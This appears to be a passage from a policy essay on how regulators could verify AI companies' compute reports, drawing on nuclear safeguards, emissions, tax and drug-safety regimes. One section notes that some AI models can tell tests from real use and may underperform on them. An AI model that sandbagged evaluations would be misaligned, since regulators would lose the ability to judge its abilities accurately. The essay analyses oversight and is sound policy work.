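The capability gained from each FLOP depends on the data and the training method, and it rises every year. If better algorithms multiply it by 2 to 6 each year, it grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 between quarterly reports and 4 to 36 over two years. An inspector comparing this quarter's chip-hours with this quarter's bills can ignore that growth, but a legislature has to account for it when writing a number of FLOP into law.

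*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, cites a correlation of over 95% between a model's compute and its performance on standard benchmarks. Even with a correlation that high, performance gives only a rough estimate of compute. If the compute of the models being compared has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 30), an estimate based on performance would typically be wrong by 1.5 × √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.47 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about three. That is accurate enough to tell a leading model from a very old one, but not to determine whether a model near a compute threshold is above or below it.

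Regulators also can't tell from chip-hours whether the work was harmless. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) compares AI training with uranium enrichment, in which the same centrifuges can produce fuel for reactors or, if they run longer in a different arrangement, material for bombs. An inspector can distinguish the two by measuring a sample, because reactor fuel usually contains 3% to 5% uranium-235 and weapons material about 90%. But Shavit acknowledges that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data.

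A regulator could update the quantity each year instead of fixing it. A technical body would identify the smallest training run known to have produced a model with a specified dangerous ability, and inspectors would aim to detect a third of the compute used in that run. If the run used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, they would aim to detect 10^25 FLOP. For the fleet of 100,000 chips described earlier, their error would have to stay below about 3.2%. If someone reached the same ability a year later with 10^25 FLOP, the limit on the error would fall to about 1.1%. If this continued for a few more years, no inspector could meet the goal, and the regulator would have to rely mainly on testing the models.

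### Work that is over

An inspector who doubts a measurement of a plutonium store can weigh it again. A regulator can likewise recount the chips in line 1 of the specimen report at any time. But the chip-hours in line 2 have already been used by the time the report arrives, and only records of them remain.

Uranium enrichment also scatters particles that inspectors can find at some distance from the plant. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear material can contradict a declaration years after the event, as North Korea's plutonium did. But if the specimen provider deleted August's logs and every copy of model B, examining the chips afterwards would reveal nothing.

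The sulphur dioxide programme is a better guide for reporting chip-hours than nuclear safeguards are, because chip-hours, like smoke, are gone by the time anyone reads the report. That programme requires continuous measurement and makes gaps in the data expensive. An AI regulator could likewise count every unlogged chip-hour as training at 50% utilisation. If the logs of 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, were missing for three days, the provider would have to add 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP to its total, about two thirds of the EU's threshold. The regulator could also require providers to keep the last saved copy of every large model they train, including failed ones. The weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive.

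Unlike smoke emissions, a computation can be repeated to check a report. This works for training, and also for inference if the provider has stored the requests. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to getting exactly the same output twice and think fairly simple methods can remove all of them. In some models, for example, the part of the network that handles one customer's request depends on which other requests arrive at the same moment, so the provider has to store and replay the whole batch. Rounding differences disappear if the model calculates with whole numbers.

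Storage would cost little. The specimen's 1.5 quadrillion tokens come to about 6 petabytes of text, and at $45 a terabyte the drives would cost $270,000. Processing those tokens cost $860 million at $2 per chip-hour. Privacy is a bigger problem, because some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data stored. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector pick a random sample from hashes of the data, so that the provider has to keep only the sample. Replaying the sample would confirm that the logged work happened as described, but it wouldn't uncover work that the provider never logged.

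### Copies that no balance shows

Removing plutonium from a store makes the store lighter, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so every balance in the specimen report still adds up. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The recipient doesn't have to repeat the original training and can adapt the model with little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For model A, that would be under 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the European and American thresholds.

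Training compute therefore shows who made a model, but not who has it. This matters little if a regulator only wants to know what a provider trained, since the provider still has to declare model A. But training compute is almost useless for finding out which companies have dangerous models, because a company with a copy of someone else's best model can truthfully report that it trained nothing. The company would still need a lot of chips to run the copy for many users, so lines 1 and 2 are a better guide here than line 3.

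The report could include a register that lists each site holding a complete copy of a model, along with the model's hash and the number of chips running it. The register would cover copies the provider makes for its own purposes, such as serving customers from a data centre abroad, but not stolen copies.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests preventing theft with security strong enough to keep the model inside a data centre, combined with close monitoring of that data centre. It also describes a way to stop chips from joining a large training run by dividing them into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections can carry text to customers but not the traffic that training needs. They would probably hinder thieves too, because copying out a terabyte at one megabyte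 per second takes almost 12 days. Neither measure helps once a company has published a model's weights. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Sastry and colleagues, who support governing AI through compute, found no direct nuclear parallel to this risk.

### Who else has a reason to tell the truth

Tax authorities trust an employer's report of wages partly because the employer and the worker have opposing interests. The employer deducts wages from its taxable profit, so it pays more tax if it reports too little, while the worker pays more if the employer reports too much.

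A cloud company's bill offers similar protection, but only for the amount of computing. The specimen provider rents 90% of its chips, so its suppliers can confirm 90% of its chip-hours. The only outside evidence of what the chips were used for is customers' payments, which cover the 39% of hours spent on inference for customers. No outsider has a stake in describing the other 61% correctly, and that share includes all training, research and internal use. For a company that owned its chips and used its models only internally, the 90% and the 39% would both be zero. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies the same weakness in comparisons with banking rules, which work through intermediaries, because computing on a company's own premises doesn't involve any.

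Americans misreport 1% of wages but 55% of income with little or no outside reporting, which suggests that AI companies' reports could be much less accurate without a similar outside check. AI companies may report more accurately than self-employed people, since they have professional accountants and many more employees who would have to keep quiet about misreporting.

A regulator can create some of the missing conflict of interest. It could require a company's data centres to bill the company's AI division for each large job, as multinational groups already bill their own subsidiaries. Both sides would have the same owner, so these bills would be weaker evidence than a supplier's, but they would create a second set of records and involve more people. The regulator could also compare the company's reports with what it tells investors. A company wants its computing power to look large when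 it is raising money and small when it is trying to avoid regulation. If it tells investors that it has 700,000 chips and the regulator that it has 500,000, the regulator can ask it to explain the difference.

### Tests and the models that take them

Some AI models can tell tests from real use, and a model might perform below its ability on a test without anyone at the company intending it. By contrast, chimneys don't react to an inspector's instruments, and Volkswagen's cars reacted to laboratory tests only because engineers had written software for that purpose. Governments could punish Volkswagen for this, but the threat of a fine doesn't deter an AI model, though it can make the company look harder for this behaviour.

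Since a high score is better evidence than a low one, a law can safely impose extra duties on models with high scores. It shouldn't exempt a model from any duty just because its score is low.

Inspectors would depend less on a model's behaviour if they could examine its workings directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside AI models, but according to the paper, their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

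In the meantime, Ansari suggests borrowing from drug safety, where regulators collect reports of side effects long after approving a medicine. They learn how the product behaves in actual use, and because they run the reporting system themselves, the information doesn't all have to come through the manufacturer. This approach suits models with millions of users, but only a company's own staff could report problems with a model used internally. Aviation may be a more helpful example there. Ansari stresses that it keeps safety reports separate from questions of liability, and accident investigators independent of both airlines and regulators. With similar protections, an engineer who saw a model behave oddly could report it without worrying about who would be blamed.

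Comparisons over time also need a standard that lasts. Europe tested cars with much the same driving cycle for more than twenty years. But CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, would have lasted for about five quarterly reports.

Running older models on new tests can connect those tests with old ones. A saved model is an unusually stable reference because a file with a known hash doesn't change, whereas the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram until 2019 drifted by about 50 micrograms relative to its copies over a century. A government institute that kept such models would have to keep the old software working and add a newer model every year or so, because the old ones would soon score close to zero on the hardest tests.

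### What is easier to check

The US tax authority receives about 160 million individual returns a year and can thoroughly audit only a tiny sample. The Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies, so an AI regulator could examine all of them. But 15 companies are too few to calculate a reliable error rate, as the tax authority does.

Chips are also easier to count than most nuclear material, because they come as separate items with serial numbers, like the fuel at a power reactor.

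Few companies make AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start the search for existing chips with several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Baker considers this supply chain more concentrated than uranium's. That may change as China builds up its own industry and companies learn to train models across many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sketches scenarios in which the leverage from concentrated manufacturing erodes sometime between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but a sales register needs no new technology and could be running well before 2032.

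The software that assigns jobs to chips keeps records automatically, because engineers need them to run the data centre, whereas a self-employed plumber has to remember to write down each payment. But digital logs are easy to edit, so this advantage depends largely on hashing them early, so that later changes can be detected.

Large data centres are hard to hide because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which shows up in infrared images. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Amazon's 960-megawatt data-centre campus beside an American nuclear power station, and argues that inspectors could detect and monitor both the campus and the power station.

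*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several smaller sites, each with around 5,000 chips, might together carry out a large training run. With cooling, 5,000 H100s need about 7 megawatts, no more than many factories use, and twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest models. The paper also cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This view seems too pessimistic for company reports, at least while the leading providers still use huge, well-known sites.

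Baker and colleagues compare compute with the other resources AI companies need by how specific each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Inspecting a more specialised resource reveals less about people's unrelated business.

| Resource | Specific to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
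| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water for cooling | No | Varies |

Only chips do well on both criteria, which supports the decision to base reports on them. The comparison covers only what goes into AI, so it doesn't show that computing is easier to account for than plutonium or wages.

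### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Supporters of the nuclear comparison differ in how much they want to copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes adapting the controls on nuclear material directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares AI training to uranium enrichment because each depends on an input that can be regulated because it is hard to make.

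Baker makes a more careful case, based on the three main kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on the weapons that the superpowers hold, and bans on test explosions. For each kind, Baker found no known major failure of the strongest inspection system in wide use, although weaker earlier systems missed serious violations. Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking AI training could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. But this would require affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an initial system that governments could quickly expand. Baker also concedes that nuclear inspectors have never had to detect violations with limited access to software, chips or models.

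Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the objections to the comparison. Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart emphasises that AI is digital and hard to detect. Other critics mention the leading role of private companies, the speed of development and the lack of agreement about the risks. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts that the possible consequences of AI are comparable to those of nuclear weapons but argues that AI spreads too quickly for treaties to keep up.

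Several of these objections are much weaker for company reports. Regulators already supervise private companies, and a government can require a report without negotiating a treaty or waiting for the world to agree about the risks. The objection about AI's many uses still applies, because a full account of a company's chips reveals a lot about its ordinary business. Copying and the changing value of a FLOP are as much of a problem for a domestic regulator as for an international one.

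Hatz replies to critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ, because it can supply concepts, show past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't justify expecting AI inspections to work as well as nuclear ones. For example, a regulator can learn from Iraq to look beyond what a company has declared without assuming that chips behave like uranium.

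Ansari would use different comparisons for different parts of AI. Arms control suits training hardware, which consists of valuable items in a few large facilities. Inference is spread over vast numbers of small requests, so it is more like bank transfers, although Ansari doesn't consider banking, drug safety or aviation a complete match. Rules modelled on banking could also take a long time to develop, since the international rules against money laundering took thirty years.

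Nuclear inspection also started small. According to Baker, each of its strongest systems replaced a weaker one, and the inspections that now cover all of a country's nuclear facilities initially covered only research reactors. A first AI report limited to chips and large training runs would fit that pattern, provided the law let the regulator add more items later.
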